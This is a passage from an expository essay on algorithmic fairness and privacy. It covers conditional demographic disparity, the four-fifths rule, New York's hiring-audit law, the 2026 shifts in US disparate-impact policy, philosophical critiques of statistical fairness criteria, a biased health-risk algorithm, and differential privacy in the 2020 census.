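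A program could reproduce any one of these decisions, but a formula that fits one case often contradicts another. Sometimes the Court has looked only at the people a rule harms, and sometimes only at those it benefits. Wachter and colleagues point out that many judgments implicitly depend on whether the protected group makes up most of the people harmed. This test works tolerably for women, who are about half of the population, but badly for minorities. A company with 100 white and 10 black employees could make a decision that harms all 10 black employees and still pass the test if the decision also harmed 10 white employees. A ban on beards at work would pass too. About 37% of British men had facial hair and about 0.8% were practising Sikhs, so Sikhs would make up only about 2% of the men affected.

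### Evidence for a judge

In *Seymour-Smith* the Court also described what it considered the best approach, which is to compare the men and women who can satisfy a rule with those who cannot. Wachter and colleagues base their own proposal on this. Let *A* be the protected group's share of the people who benefit from a decision, and *D* its share of the people who lose out. *Demographic disparity* exists if *D* is greater than *A*. *Conditional demographic disparity* (CDD) uses the same comparison among people who share some relevant characteristic *R*:

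*D*ᵣ > *A*ᵣ.

Suppose a company uses software to choose drivers and analysts from 200 male and 200 female applicants:

| Job | Men hired | Women hired | Women's share of those hired | Women's share of those rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | 96 of 160 | 24 of 40 | 20% | 20% |
| Analyst | 12 of 40 | 32 of 160 | 73% | 82% |
| Both jobs | 108 of 200 | 56 of 200 | 34% | 61% |

Across both jobs, women make up 34% of the people hired and 61% of those rejected, a gap of 27 points. There is no gap among drivers and a gap of 9 points among analysts. Wachter and colleagues would summarize the result by averaging the figures for the two jobs, weighted by the number of applicants. Women then make up 46% of those hired and 51% of those rejected, a gap of 5 points. Most of the original gap arose because women mainly applied for the job that was harder to get.

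Applying the method to six departments from the Berkeley admissions data changes a 14-point gap against women into a 2-point difference in their favour.

Wachter and colleagues propose CDD as standard evidence that both sides could use, not as a test of whether the company broke the law. The judge would still decide which characteristics to group by, how large a gap is too large and whether the company can justify it. They think only courts, legislators and regulators have the democratic legitimacy to make these choices. A developer who built a threshold into the software would be making them without that legitimacy.

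The choice of *R* matters most. If the company's advertising software had shown the driver's job mainly to men, grouping by job would hide the discrimination. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's objection to the usual analysis of Berkeley applies here too, since the choice of department may be part of what makes the outcome unfair. CDD can't settle whether grouping by job is appropriate, but a judge can use it to see how much the result depends on that choice. Like other tests of statistical parity, CDD requires no record of who would have done the job well.

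### The four-fifths rule

American regulators did adopt a numerical test in 1978, when the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and three other federal bodies issued the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*. Under the guidelines' *four-fifths rule*, the agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of disparate impact if it is less than 80% of the rate for the group with the highest rate. The company above hired 28% of women and 54% of men, so its *impact ratio* is 0.28/0.54, or 0.52, which is below the 0.8 threshold.

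The ratio does not depend on how many people applied, so it has the same weakness as the ten-point rule that Ferrara and colleagues tested. If an employer hires 5 of 10 men and 3 of 10 women, the ratio is 0.6, so the employer fails. An employer who picked 8 of those 20 applicants by lottery would fail about 65% of the time, because only an even split passes. If a large employer hires 500 of 1,000 men and 410 of 1,000 women, the ratio is 0.82 and the employer passes. Yet a lottery would produce a gap that large less than once in 10,000 draws. The guidelines make exceptions for small numbers and for smaller differences that are statistically significant.

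The result also depends on which outcome the auditor counts. In *Seymour-Smith*, women qualified at 0.89 times the rate of men, which would pass. But 22.6% of men and 31.1% of women failed to qualify, so men failed at 0.73 times the rate of women, which would not pass.

The rule is a sensible enough way for agencies with limited staff to decide whom to investigate. In *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022) trace how computer scientists changed it. A 2015 paper by Michael Feldman and colleagues defined a dataset as having disparate impact if the minority's rate of good outcomes is at most 80% of the majority's. This turned what agencies would "generally" regard as evidence into a definition. It also extended a rule about hiring to any yes-or-no decision, and compared the minority with the majority instead of the most successful group. The new formula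 therefore detects no disparate impact when a minority does better than the majority, however badly the majority fares.

Software then spread the definition. In February 2022, Watkins and colleagues found that six of the seven fairness toolkits they examined suggested an 80% threshold. One, Aequitas, also applied it to other measures, including false positive rates. Microsoft's Fairlearn offered no threshold, so a data scientist who wanted one took the 80% figure from IBM's toolkit.

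A disparate-impact case has three stages. First, the plaintiff must show that a particular practice causes a disparity, and courts give more weight to significance tests than to the four-fifths rule at this stage. The employer can then show that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by pointing to an equally effective alternative that causes less disparity. The impact ratio bears only on the first stage, so a developer who adjusts a model until the ratio reaches 0.8 has not shown that the model is lawful.

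### Published ratios in New York City

New York City went further than the federal guidelines by making employers publish their ratios. Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires an employer that uses an automated tool for hiring or promotion to have an independent auditor test it every year. The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race and by combinations of the two. For a tool that gives scores, the selection rate is the share of a group that scores above the median. The employer must post the results and tell candidates about the tool. The law doesn't set a ratio below which a tool fails, and the auditor may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data.

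*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that student investigators checked 391 employers and found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The researchers couldn't tell how many of the other employers were breaking the law, because it applies only to tools that substantially assist or replace human judgment, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. An employer with a poor ratio has a reason to decide that the law doesn't apply, because a rejected candidate could use the published figure in a lawsuit.

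The city did little to check compliance. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reported that the responsible department had received two complaints in two years. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The city had chosen a statistic that any auditor could compute but had not made clear which employers had to compute it.

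### What vague standards hide

Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that the law's generality also has drawbacks. If the law names no measure, a company can choose the one that makes it look best. The German department store Bilka, for example, excluded many part-time workers, most of them women, from its pension scheme. In its defence, it pointed out that women received 81.3% of the pensions but made up only 72% of the staff.

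People also have to notice discrimination before they can complain about it. An employee may see colleagues win promotions that she doesn't get, but nobody sees the advertisements that software didn't show them. The European Court has held that claimants have no general right to data about other candidates, although a company's refusal to explain itself can count against it.

Human decisions are often even harder to examine. A manager who rejects applicants on a hunch can give a plausible reason for each rejection, and an auditor can't have the manager judge 10,000 applications again with the names changed, as they could with a program. Statistics can expose discrimination that no single decision reveals. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), which established disparate impact in American law, the workers won without having to prove that the company meant to discriminate. The lower courts had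 found no intentional discrimination, but the company's requirement of a school diploma or a test score disproportionately excluded black workers, and neither was significantly related to doing the job well.

Statistics can also favour whoever is able to produce them. Lawyers have warned of a "battle of numbers" that claimants can't afford to fight, and Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that often only a system's owner will have the data. In response, they propose a standard calculation for every case. Companies would then be unable to choose the formula, but they could still choose *R* unless a court chose it for them.

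### Where the law stands in late 2026

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classes most hiring software as high-risk. Developers of such software must examine their data for biases that could lead to discrimination prohibited by EU law, and take appropriate measures against them. The Act gives no metric or threshold for this, so developers still have to turn to the case law that Wachter and colleagues found hard to automate. Developers often lack the sensitive data they need to detect bias, but as Regoli, Castelnovo and colleagues (2023) note in *Fair Enough?*, the Act lets them process such data when this is "strictly necessary" for detecting and correcting bias.

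These duties do not yet apply. According to the *National Law Review*'s *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment that took effect in July postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 for some, including hiring tools, and August 2028 for others. The European standards bodies had missed their original deadline of April 2025 for the technical standards that are supposed to tell developers how to comply, and the European Commission gave the missing standards as a reason for the delay. Technical standards could require developers to report measures such as CDD, but if a committee of engineers set a legal threshold, it would be making the choice that Wachter and colleagues reserve for courts and legislators.

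The US federal government is abandoning disparate impact as a standard of enforcement. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel declared the EEOC's guidelines unconstitutional in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). Title VII is the part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that covers employment. The opinion's main argument is that liability for disparities pushes employers to make decisions by race. It cites the fire department of New Haven, Connecticut, which threw out the results of a promotion exam because white firefighters had done best and the department feared a lawsuit. The Supreme Court ruled in 2009 that discarding the results was itself discrimination.

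Under the opinion, a disparity would therefore be unlawful only when it strongly suggests that the employer meant to discriminate. Tests and other requirements would be presumed to be related to the job, and any practice that rationally serves a valid business purpose would be acceptable. An impact ratio of 0.5 would then prove very little by itself, and a model that picked up a harmful pattern no one intended would usually be lawful.

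According to the law firm Husch Blackwell, former leaders of the EEOC replied that the Supreme Court has enforced both kinds of discrimination claim for decades without finding a constitutional conflict, and that the opinion relies on a concurrence that only one justice signed. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the commission, argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the question under the Civil Rights Act is whether a screening device measures what the job requires. That question suits software because a hiring model may reject qualified people for reasons that even the employer can't explain. The New Haven case shows that a ratio can become a target, but the guidelines let an employer keep a test with unequal results if it can show the test is valid.

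Other agencies have moved in the same direction. The Education Department now treats school policies as discriminatory only if the discrimination is intentional, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission has also stopped using disparate impact in discrimination cases, as Law360 reports in *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*. By October the EEOC had asked the White House to review its proposal to withdraw the 1978 guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

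Disparate impact is still part of Title VII, where Congress wrote it in 1991. The Justice Department's opinion does not bind the courts, and workers can still sue. Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) therefore advises employers to keep checking for disparities. But the government will have less data for checking on employers. Associated Press' *US civil rights agency drops 60-year-old requirement* (2026) reports that the EEOC voted on 8 December to stop requiring tens of thousands of companies to report the demographics of their workforce.

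## Which easily computed concepts carry little moral weight?

An auditor can calculate an impact ratio from four counts, and that convenience helped the four-fifths rule spread far beyond the agencies that wrote it. Other fairness criteria became popular in machine learning for much the same reason. A programmer can delete a column of data, compare two percentages or plot scores against outcomes in an afternoon. Each of these steps corresponds to one such criterion, and a model can satisfy any of them while treating people badly.

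### Leaving out the protected attribute

*Fairness through unawareness* requires only that a model not receive the protected attribute as an input. Suppose a bank trains a model on the past decisions of its loan officers, who approved 80% of white applicants and 20% of equally creditworthy black applicants. The bank deletes race from the records but keeps the applicant's neighbourhood:

| | North of the city | South of the city |
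|---|---|---|
| Black applicants (approved) | 450 (90) | 50 (10) |
| White applicants (approved) | 50 (40) | 450 (360) |
| Approval rate | 26% | 74% |

If the model gives each applicant the decision that officers usually made in the applicant's neighbourhood, it will approve everyone in the south and nobody in the north. It will therefore approve 90% of white applicants and 10% of black applicants, a wider gap than the officers produced when they knew everyone's race.

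The bank could delete the neighbourhood too, but it would have no clear point at which to stop deleting variables. In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) point out that nearly every variable in common use is at least partly correlated with a protected attribute, including some that most people consider legitimate, such as education in hiring. They also recall the literacy tests, which didn't mention race but which American officials used until the 1960s to keep black citizens from voting.

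Leaving sex out of a risk score can itself cause harm. COMPAS ignores sex, but women in Broward County reoffended less often than men with similar records. According to Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023), about 55% of women with a score of 7 reoffended, compared with 65% of men, and a woman with a 7 was about as risky as a man with a 5. A judge who treats men and women with the same score alike is therefore stricter with women relative to their risk. Wisconsin uses separate tools for men and women for this reason.

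### Equal shares of yeses

Demographic parity requires a model to make positive predictions for the same share of every group. If a lender knows exactly who will repay, and that is 50 of the 100 applicants in one group and 20 of the 100 in another, then correct predictions violate demographic parity. The lender could satisfy it by knowingly making 30 wrong predictions, either that 30 people in the second group will repay or that 30 people in the first group will default.

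Equalizing rates between groups can also cause errors in medicine, where nobody gains from them. Corbett-Davies and colleagues estimated diabetes risk from age, weight and race for about 15,000 American adults. Medical advice is to test anyone whose risk is at least 1.5%, which covers 81% of Asian Americans and 69% of white Americans. A health service could test 75% of each group by raising the threshold to 2.2% for Asian patients and lowering it to 1% for white patients. Some Asian patients would then miss a test they need, and some white patients would be tested unnecessarily.

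Demographic parity remains popular partly because the alternatives require more data. *On Consequentialism and Fairness* (2020) notes that to check calibration or equal true positive rates, auditors need the true outcome even for people who were turned down, and a bank never finds out whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid.

### Accurate scores that leave something out

Calibration seems more demanding, because the scores must match actual outcomes. But a lender can still discriminate with calibrated scores by ignoring information. Corbett-Davies and colleagues describe a bank that estimates risk from postal codes alone. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose everyone in the south of a city has a 10% chance of defaulting. In the north, half of the black applicants and half of the white applicants have high incomes and a 10% chance of defaulting, while the rest have low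 incomes and a 30% chance. The bank lends to anyone whose estimated risk is 15% or less.

| | Black applicants | White applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Live in the north | 900 of 1,000 | 100 of 1,000 |
| Approved on neighbourhood alone | 100 | 900 |
| Approved on neighbourhood and income | 550 | 950 |

If the bank looks only at neighbourhoods, everyone in the north gets a score of 20%. The score is calibrated, since 20% of black northerners and 20% of white northerners default. But 450 black applicants who are as safe as anyone in the south don't get a loan. The bank also loses their business, so a lender interested only in profit would look at incomes. A prejudiced or careless lender might not, and its scores would still be perfectly calibrated.

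If calibration requires only that a score correspond to the same risk in every group, even a score that ranks people in reverse order of risk can satisfy it. Corbett-Davies and Goel give the example of a model that assigns each person one minus their true risk. The safest people get the highest scores, and the scores are equally misleading in every group.

### Two meanings of "equality of opportunity"

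In 2016 the computer scientists Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nathan Srebro named the criterion of equal true positive rates "equality of opportunity". In lending, it means that people who would repay have the same chance of getting a loan whichever group they belong to. Perfect predictions always satisfy this criterion, so it avoids a serious fault of demographic parity, which can rule them out.

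Political philosophers have used the phrase "equality of opportunity" for much longer, and for more than one ideal. *Formal* equality of opportunity exists when anyone may apply for a position and the selectors judge everyone by the same relevant standard. John Rawls's *fair* equality of opportunity also requires that people with the same talent and the same willingness to use it have the same prospects, whatever class they were born into.

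Suppose 1,000 rich students and 1,000 poor students apply to a university. Because the rich students went to better schools, 500 of them would graduate if admitted, compared with 100 of the poor students. The university admits 400 of the 500 and 80 of the 100. The true positive rate is 80% in both groups, so the university satisfies Hardt's criterion. But if talent and ambition are spread evenly between rich and poor, it falls far short of Rawls's, because the poor students had worse schooling for years before they applied. The true positive rate doesn't reflect that disadvantage because it measures only admissions decisions.

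Hardt's criterion can also conflict with formal equality of opportunity. If most of the rich students who would graduate are obvious cases and most of the poor ones are borderline, a single cutoff will admit a larger share of the rich ones. To equalize the shares, the university would have to judge the two groups by different standards. Many people would support a lower cutoff for poor students because those students are disadvantaged, but the criterion would also require a lower cutoff for rich students if they were the borderline cases.

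The equal opportunity criterion captures something that matters to a qualified applicant, and it was never proposed as a theory of justice. But its name can lead people to think that a model with equal true positive rates has achieved what Rawls wanted, when the measure is only loosely connected to his ideas. *Fairness and Machine Fairness*, a poster by three philosophers, proposes a framework for connecting fairness measures with their egalitarian roots and with the standards that justify using them in a given context.

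### People, coins and rooms

In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, the philosopher Brian Hedden (2021) rejects nearly all the statistical criteria as requirements of fairness. He imagines a population in which each person receives a random coin labeled with its chance of landing heads. Each person then goes at random to room A or room B, and a program predicts how their coin will land. It uses the label as the person's score and predicts heads if the score is above 0.5. Hedden considers the program perfectly fair because it ignores the rooms and no other method could be expected to do as well.

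In room A, 12 people have coins labeled 0.75 and 8 have coins labeled 0.125. In room B, 10 people have coins labeled 0.6 and 10 have coins labeled 0.4. If the coins land heads exactly as often as the labels imply, the results are:

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| People who get heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Predicted heads | 12 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
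| Positive predictive value | 75% | 60% |
| Wrong predictions | 4 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| Average score of people who get heads | 0.69 | 0.52 |

Hedden examines eleven criteria, and the program violates all of them except calibration within groups. The impossibility theorems can't explain these violations, because the base rates are equal. The program makes more mistakes in room B because the coins there are closer to 50–50. Hedden argues that if a perfectly fair program can violate a criterion, that criterion can't be necessary for fairness.

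Hedden is more tentative about calibration. If the scores weren't calibrated, anyone relying on them would have to treat people differently because of their room, which looks unfair. But Hedden doesn't think calibration is sufficient for fairness, and the example of the bank that looked only at neighbourhoods supports that.

In the 2022 paper "People Are Not Coins", Eleonora Viganò and colleagues reply that the label on a coin is a fact about that coin, whereas a model predicts a defendant's behavior from how similar people have behaved. They think this difference matters morally, so criteria that aren't necessary for predictions about coins may still be necessary for predictions based on other people's data. One can also object that the occupants of room B have no history of being oppressed as a group, and that being in a room doesn't affect how a coin lands. Race affects where people live,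 what they earn and how often the police stop them.

Hedden grants that the example is unrealistic in these respects, but one fair program that violates a criterion is enough to show that fairness in general doesn't require that criterion. Hedden also offers a version without coins. It assigns real people to the two rooms at random and uses any model whose scores match each person's actual probability of any given behaviour, such as defaulting on a loan. The model can still violate the ten criteria without being unfair to anyone because of their room.

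That version answers part of the objection, but it assumes that the model has the right probability for each person, which is usually what's in dispute with real data. When the bank looked only at neighbourhoods, it turned down 89% of the black applicants who would have repaid and 9% of the white ones. An auditor who checked only calibration would have missed this, so the critics are right that error rates matter in practice. But if the bank also considers income and judges everyone by the best estimate it can make, it will still turn down 39% of the black applicants who would have repaid and 4% of the white ones, because more of the black applicants live in the north and have low incomes. The large gap was a good reason to investigate the bank, but fairness in prediction can't require closing it completely.

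Hedden accepts that a violation may be evidence of unfairness, and that society may be unjust even if a prediction is fair. Some injustices are better corrected elsewhere. For example, a city that charges drivers to enter at rush hour can compensate poorer residents with a tax cut instead of complicating the charge. But if nobody will enact the tax cut, there may be good reason to change the charge. The makers of a predictive model are often in that position, since they can change the model but not the tax system.

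### Policies that are worse on every count

Hedden's argument concerns whether a fair model may violate a criterion. Corbett-Davies and colleagues ask what happens when someone enforces one.

They begin with cases like diabetes testing, where testing one patient doesn't prevent another from being tested. If early treatment is worth 50 times the cost of a test, it makes sense to test everyone whose risk is above 1/50, or 2%. They prove that for almost every set of risk distributions, no policy that is best for the patients satisfies demographic parity or has equal false positive rates. Here "almost every" means that exceptions exist, but a set of distributions drawn at random would have zero probability of being one.

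College admissions are harder, because places are limited and people disagree about what matters. Suppose every member of an admissions committee wants both a better-prepared class and a more diverse one, but they weigh the two aims differently. A policy is *strongly Pareto dominated* if some other feasible policy is better by every member's standards. *Counterfactual equalized odds* requires equal admission rates across races among applicants who would graduate if admitted, and also among applicants who wouldn't. Corbett-Davies and colleagues prove that almost every policy that satisfies this criterion is strongly Pareto dominated. Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues published an earlier form of the proof in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022).

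The reason is roughly that there are more equations than unknowns. A policy that isn't dominated admits everyone above some cutoff, which may differ between groups, so with two groups the committee chooses two cutoffs. The limit on places gives one equation that the cutoffs must satisfy. Counterfactual equalized odds adds two more, one for the applicants who would graduate and one for the rest. Three equations in two unknowns have a solution only by coincidence. Demographic parity adds just one equation, so a policy can sometimes satisfy it without being dominated, and the theorem doesn't apply to it.

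Under fairly mild conditions, counterfactual fairness requires the college to admit people by lottery. For the applicant with the highest chance of admission, it requires that chance to equal the average chance of the applicant's possible counterparts of the other race. An average can equal the maximum only if every value in it does, so all the counterparts must have the maximum chance too. If changing someone's race could have led to any test score, the counterparts include everyone of the other race. The same reasoning in the other direction shows that everyone of the applicant's own race must also have the maximum chance. The college does not have to use a lottery if, for example, changing race would always shift a score by the same number of points.

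These theorems are easy to overstate. A dominated policy is worse for everyone on the committee, but not for every applicant, since an applicant who gets in only because of a lottery is better off. The proof also assumes that people care only about preparation and diversity, and anyone who values equal treatment for its own sake could reject that assumption. The better policies generally use different cutoffs for different groups, and in 2023 the US Supreme Court barred colleges from explicitly considering race in admissions. Still, the theorems show that anyone who defends these criteria on the grounds that they help disadvantaged groups needs to check whether they do.

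### When cost stood in for need

All these criteria can also go wrong because of the outcome they use. In a 2019 article in *Science*, Ziad Obermeyer and three colleagues studied a real counterpart of the hospital that predicts costs when it cares about need. Many American health systems used a program to choose patients for "high-risk care management", which gives extra attention to people with complex needs. Optum, part of UnitedHealth Group, developed the program, as Senator Ron Wyden (2024) told a Senate hearing.

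Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias* describes how the program predicted each patient's future healthcare costs and turned the prediction into a risk score. Patients in the top 3% qualified automatically, and those between the 55th and 96th percentiles could qualify if their doctors agreed. Obermeyer's team had data on the illnesses and bills of nearly 50,000 patients at one hospital, so they could compare the health of black and white patients with the same score.

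At the 97th percentile of the program's scores, black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients. Black patients made up 17.7% of those who qualified automatically, and the team calculated that they would have made up 46.5% without the bias. The program was calibrated for cost, since black and white patients with the same score later cost about the same. But black patients received less treatment for the same illnesses, so a black patient who cost $5,000 was on average sicker than a white patient who cost the same.

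The developer found the same bias in its own data on more than 3.5 million patients, then worked with the researchers on a new target that combined predicted costs with predicted chronic conditions. PBS's *Widely used algorithm for follow up care in hospitals is racially biased* reports that the original program had failed to account for nearly 50,000 chronic conditions among black patients, and that changing the target reduced this by 84%, to fewer than 8,000.

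A fairness criterion wouldn't have fixed the program if its outcome was still cost. Using data that Obermeyer's team released, Corbett-Davies and colleagues trained a model to find patients with high costs and gave it 1,000 places to fill:

| | Patients who had high costs | Black patients |
|---|---|---|
| No fairness criterion | 758 | 205 |
| Equal false negative rates | 747 | 113 |

Black patients in these data were more likely than white patients to have high costs overall, even though they cost less than equally sick white patients. The unconstrained model therefore missed a smaller share of high-cost black patients than of high-cost white patients. Equalizing these rates required raising the threshold for black patients, and nearly half of those selected lost their places. Among women aged 25 to 34, where the pattern of costs was reversed, the same criterion helped black patients.

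Even the number of illnesses may be the wrong target. The program exists to improve people's health, and the sickest patients are not always those it can help most. In the same data, the number of chronic conditions a patient had was barely correlated (0.05) with how much the program was likely to help. The estimate is rough because it came from a simple regression, but it raises the question of whether "need" should mean being ill or being able to benefit from care, which more data cannot settle.

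### Goodhart's law

In the 1970s the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical patterns tend to break down when a government relies on them to control the economy. The popular version of *Goodhart's law* is that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

Sometimes an easily computed measure carries little moral weight because people game it. A hospital can lower its 30-day readmission rate, for example, by delaying readmissions until day 31. Demographic parity is also easy to game. A lender that has to approve equal shares of two groups could choose carefully in one group and at random in the other. More people in the second group would then default, and the lender could cite those defaults to justify having distrusted them.

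A measure can also fail when nobody is gaming it. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) considers models that predict arrests because nobody can observe all crimes. If two people have the same number of past arrests but one lives where there are many more police, that person has probably committed fewer crimes, since it takes fewer to build up the same record there, but is more likely to be arrested again. Adding neighbourhood to the model will therefore make it better at predicting arrests and may make it worse at predicting crimes.

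They prove that a designer should leave out a feature if, among people who are alike in the other inputs, higher values of it go with more of the proxy but less of the true outcome, or the reverse. This simple version of the rule assumes that the feature has a linear effect on the prediction. The rule is hard to apply because a designer usually can't measure the true outcome. In their study of felony arrests in one US county, they had to simulate the crimes. But the rule shows why a model can get better at predicting the proxy without getting better at predicting the true outcome.

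An easily computed measure can also displace the concept it stands for because people check only the measure. A failed 2019 Idaho bill would have required courts' pretrial risk tools to have equal error rates across groups. If it had passed, a developer could have complied by making a tool less accurate for one group, and the law would have treated that tool as fairer than an accurate one. Software that automatically adjusts a model until it meets a criterion carries a similar risk, because its users see that the model passes but may never see the alternatives that would have served people better.

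### The case for simple metrics

Simple metrics do have advantages. Corbett-Davies and colleagues, who criticize them at length, acknowledge that people can apply them in almost any field with little specialist knowledge and can automate the tests. An auditor can compare two lenders, or the same lender in two years, and anyone with the data can repeat the arithmetic. Simple rules may also earn trust. Patients may be more willing to accept a medical tool if it ignores race, and ignoring race sometimes reduces accuracy less than one might expect.

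Corbett-Davies and colleagues prefer instead to weigh the costs and benefits of each policy in its own setting. They admit that this is difficult and doesn't scale easily. It also gives whoever does the weighing a lot of freedom. A lender that estimates the benefits of its own policy can probably find a justification for any gap, and outsiders will find a long list of estimates harder to challenge than a single percentage.

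Human decisions often follow no stated standard. A doctor who refers patients by instinct has never had to choose between cost and illness as a target, so there is no explicit choice for others to criticize. That is a reason to measure doctors' decisions too, but it doesn't justify using a bad metric. Optum's program, by contrast, gave every patient a score and had a written target, which allowed Obermeyer's team to find its bias. They exposed it with a simple metric of their own, the number of chronic illnesses among patients with the same score.

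## Is differential privacy a case where both demands are met?

An impact ratio or a calibration plot is easy to compute but can leave out most of what matters morally. Grote and Huang offer *differential privacy* as a more successful case. Cynthia Dwork and three other computer scientists introduced it in 2006 as a limit on how much published results can depend on any one person's data. Grote and Huang think its exactness helped it spread to governments and companies, because everyone in a negotiation can refer to the same two numbers, ε and δ, and know what they guarantee.

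### The definition

Let *M* be a procedure that takes a dataset and publishes something about it, with some randomness. Let *D* and *D*′ be two datasets that are identical except for one person's data. *M* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set *S* of possible results,

P(*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*) ≤ e^ε × P(*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*) + δ.

The left side is the chance that the published result falls in *S* when the procedure runs on *D*. The right side has the corresponding chance for *D*′, multiplied by e^ε, where e is about 2.718. If ε and δ are both 0, the two chances are equal, so the result reveals nothing about the person. A larger ε lets the chances differ more.

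The δ allows a small departure from that limit. It must be far below 1/*n* for a dataset of *n* people, because a procedure that picked one person at random and published their whole record would satisfy the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/*n*.

*Randomized response*, which the statistician Stanley Warner proposed in 1965 for surveys on embarrassing subjects, is a simple example. Each person answers a yes-or-no question truthfully with probability 3/4 and falsely with probability 1/4. A "yes" is three times as likely from someone whose true answer is yes as from someone whose true answer is no, and the reverse holds for a "no". This ratio of 3 is e^ε, so ε is ln 3, or about 1.1, and δ is 0.

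The surveyor can still estimate the share of people, *p*, whose true answer is yes. The expected share of yeses is

*q* = ¾*p* + ¼(1 − *p*) = ¼ + ½*p*,

so *p* = 2*q* − ½. If 350 of 1,000 people say yes, the estimate is 20%. The price is a margin of error of about 6 percentage points, compared with 2.5 if everyone had told the truth. With only 25 people the margin would be about 37 points, so the method is nearly useless for the small intersectional groups that auditors already struggle to assess.

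The guarantee is worst-case because the inequality has to hold for every possible dataset and every result. It holds whatever an attacker already knows. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that your true answer is yes can raise that estimate to at most 25% after hearing your response, even if they know everyone else's true answer.

Privacy losses add up when people answer more than one question. The probabilities of independent responses multiply, so the ratios multiply too, and the εs add. If you answered the same question eleven times, with fresh randomness each time, the largest possible ratio would be 3¹¹, or 177,147, and ε would be about 12. A surveyor who took your most common answer would be right 97% of the time. An organization that wants to keep its promise therefore has to set a total *privacy budget* and stop publishing when it runs out. More refined calculations make ε grow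 more slowly in return for a small δ, but the loss still accumulates.

Some harms fall outside the definition. If a study finds that smoking causes cancer, an insurer may charge a smoker more. That isn't a loss of differential privacy, because the study would have reached the same conclusion without that smoker's data.

### The 2020 census

American law forbids the Census Bureau to publish data that identify a person. From 1990 the bureau protected its census tables partly by *swapping*, exchanging the records of some households with those of similar households elsewhere. But Mather (2026) notes in *Big news on disclosure avoidance* that the bureau's own research found such methods were not designed to resist modern reconstruction attacks. These attacks work because each published table limits what the residents of a block could be like, and with enough tables only one list of residents may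 fit them all.

The bureau's researchers tried such an attack on the 2010 census. They reconstructed records of age, sex, race and ethnicity, linked them to commercial data and correctly identified about 52 million people, or 17% of the population. The demographers Steven Ruggles and David Van Riper objected that the researchers hadn't compared their matches with what guessing would achieve, and calculated that chance could account for most of them. The bureau's researchers later answered much of this objection by examining people whose race or ethnicity differed from the most common one in their block, since guessing the most common one would be wrong for them. In blocks that the attack had reconstructed perfectly, it could infer the race and ethnicity of 3.4 million such people with 95% accuracy.

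The Census Bureau added random noise to its 2020 counts. In the simplest version of this technique, the average error in a count is 1/ε people, whatever the size of the count. With an ε of 0.1, the average error would be ten people, which hardly matters in a city but could be half the population of a hamlet. The bureau left each state's total population exact, so the noise couldn't change how many seats in Congress a state received.

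Its software then adjusted the noisy counts so that none was negative and the smaller areas added up to the larger ones. This step removes a lot of noise but can introduce bias. If a group has no members in a block, a noisy count of −2 becomes 0, while a count of +2 may remain. The adjusted counts therefore tend to overstate groups where they are absent and understate them where they are numerous. In the adjusted counts, some blocks had children but no adults.

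Researchers disagreed about the effect on redistricting, which requires American states to have population counts by race for small areas. In 2021, Christopher Kenny and colleagues found that a test version of the data undercounted racially and politically mixed precincts, and that mapmakers could not use it to equalize district populations as strictly as courts had expected. Another team, including the mathematician Moon Duchin, found in the same year that the noise did not threaten the ability to draw reasonably balanced districts or detect racially polarized voting. Kenny's group later compared the finished method with swapping on the 2010 census and found them about equally accurate. The errors from both were generally no larger than other errors in the census, though they could be substantial in places with few people.

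### How large can ε be?

An early test version of the redistricting data used an ε of 4 for the tables about people. Users complained about the errors, and the bureau raised ε to 10.3 and finally to 17.14. The housing tables brought the total to 19.61, with a δ of one in ten billion.

Any finite ε satisfies the definition, so all these versions count as differentially private. Randomized response makes the differences easier to see:

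| ε | Chance of a false answer | Most that a 1% suspicion can rise to |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 in 2.1 | 1.1% |
| 1.1 | 1 in 4 | 2.9% |
| 4 | 1 in 56 | 36% |
| 10.3 | 1 in 30,000 | 99.7% |
| 17.14 | 1 in 28 million | 99.9996% |

Nobody would feel protected by a survey that recorded a false answer once in 28 million responses. The census figure is less alarming because it limits the combined privacy loss from all the tables about people, and an attacker would need to exploit every table perfectly to reach that limit. The bureau's researchers also found that their reconstruction attack no longer worked against the 2020 method. But this is evidence only about known attacks, and the mathematical guarantee, which was supposed to make such evidence unnecessary, is very weak at 17.14.

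Companies can also make ε look smaller by choosing what it covers. In 2017, researchers who examined Apple's software found that each item it collected from a user had an ε of 1 or 2. But the software could send many items, so the total ε could reach 16 in one day, and the privacy budget reset every day.

An auditor who knows ε and what it covers can at least spot this, whereas a company's claim that its data is "anonymized" gives an auditor nothing to check. But the definition doesn't determine what ε should be. The bureau had to make a political choice about how much accuracy to give up in a small town to protect the people who live there.

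### The ban on noise

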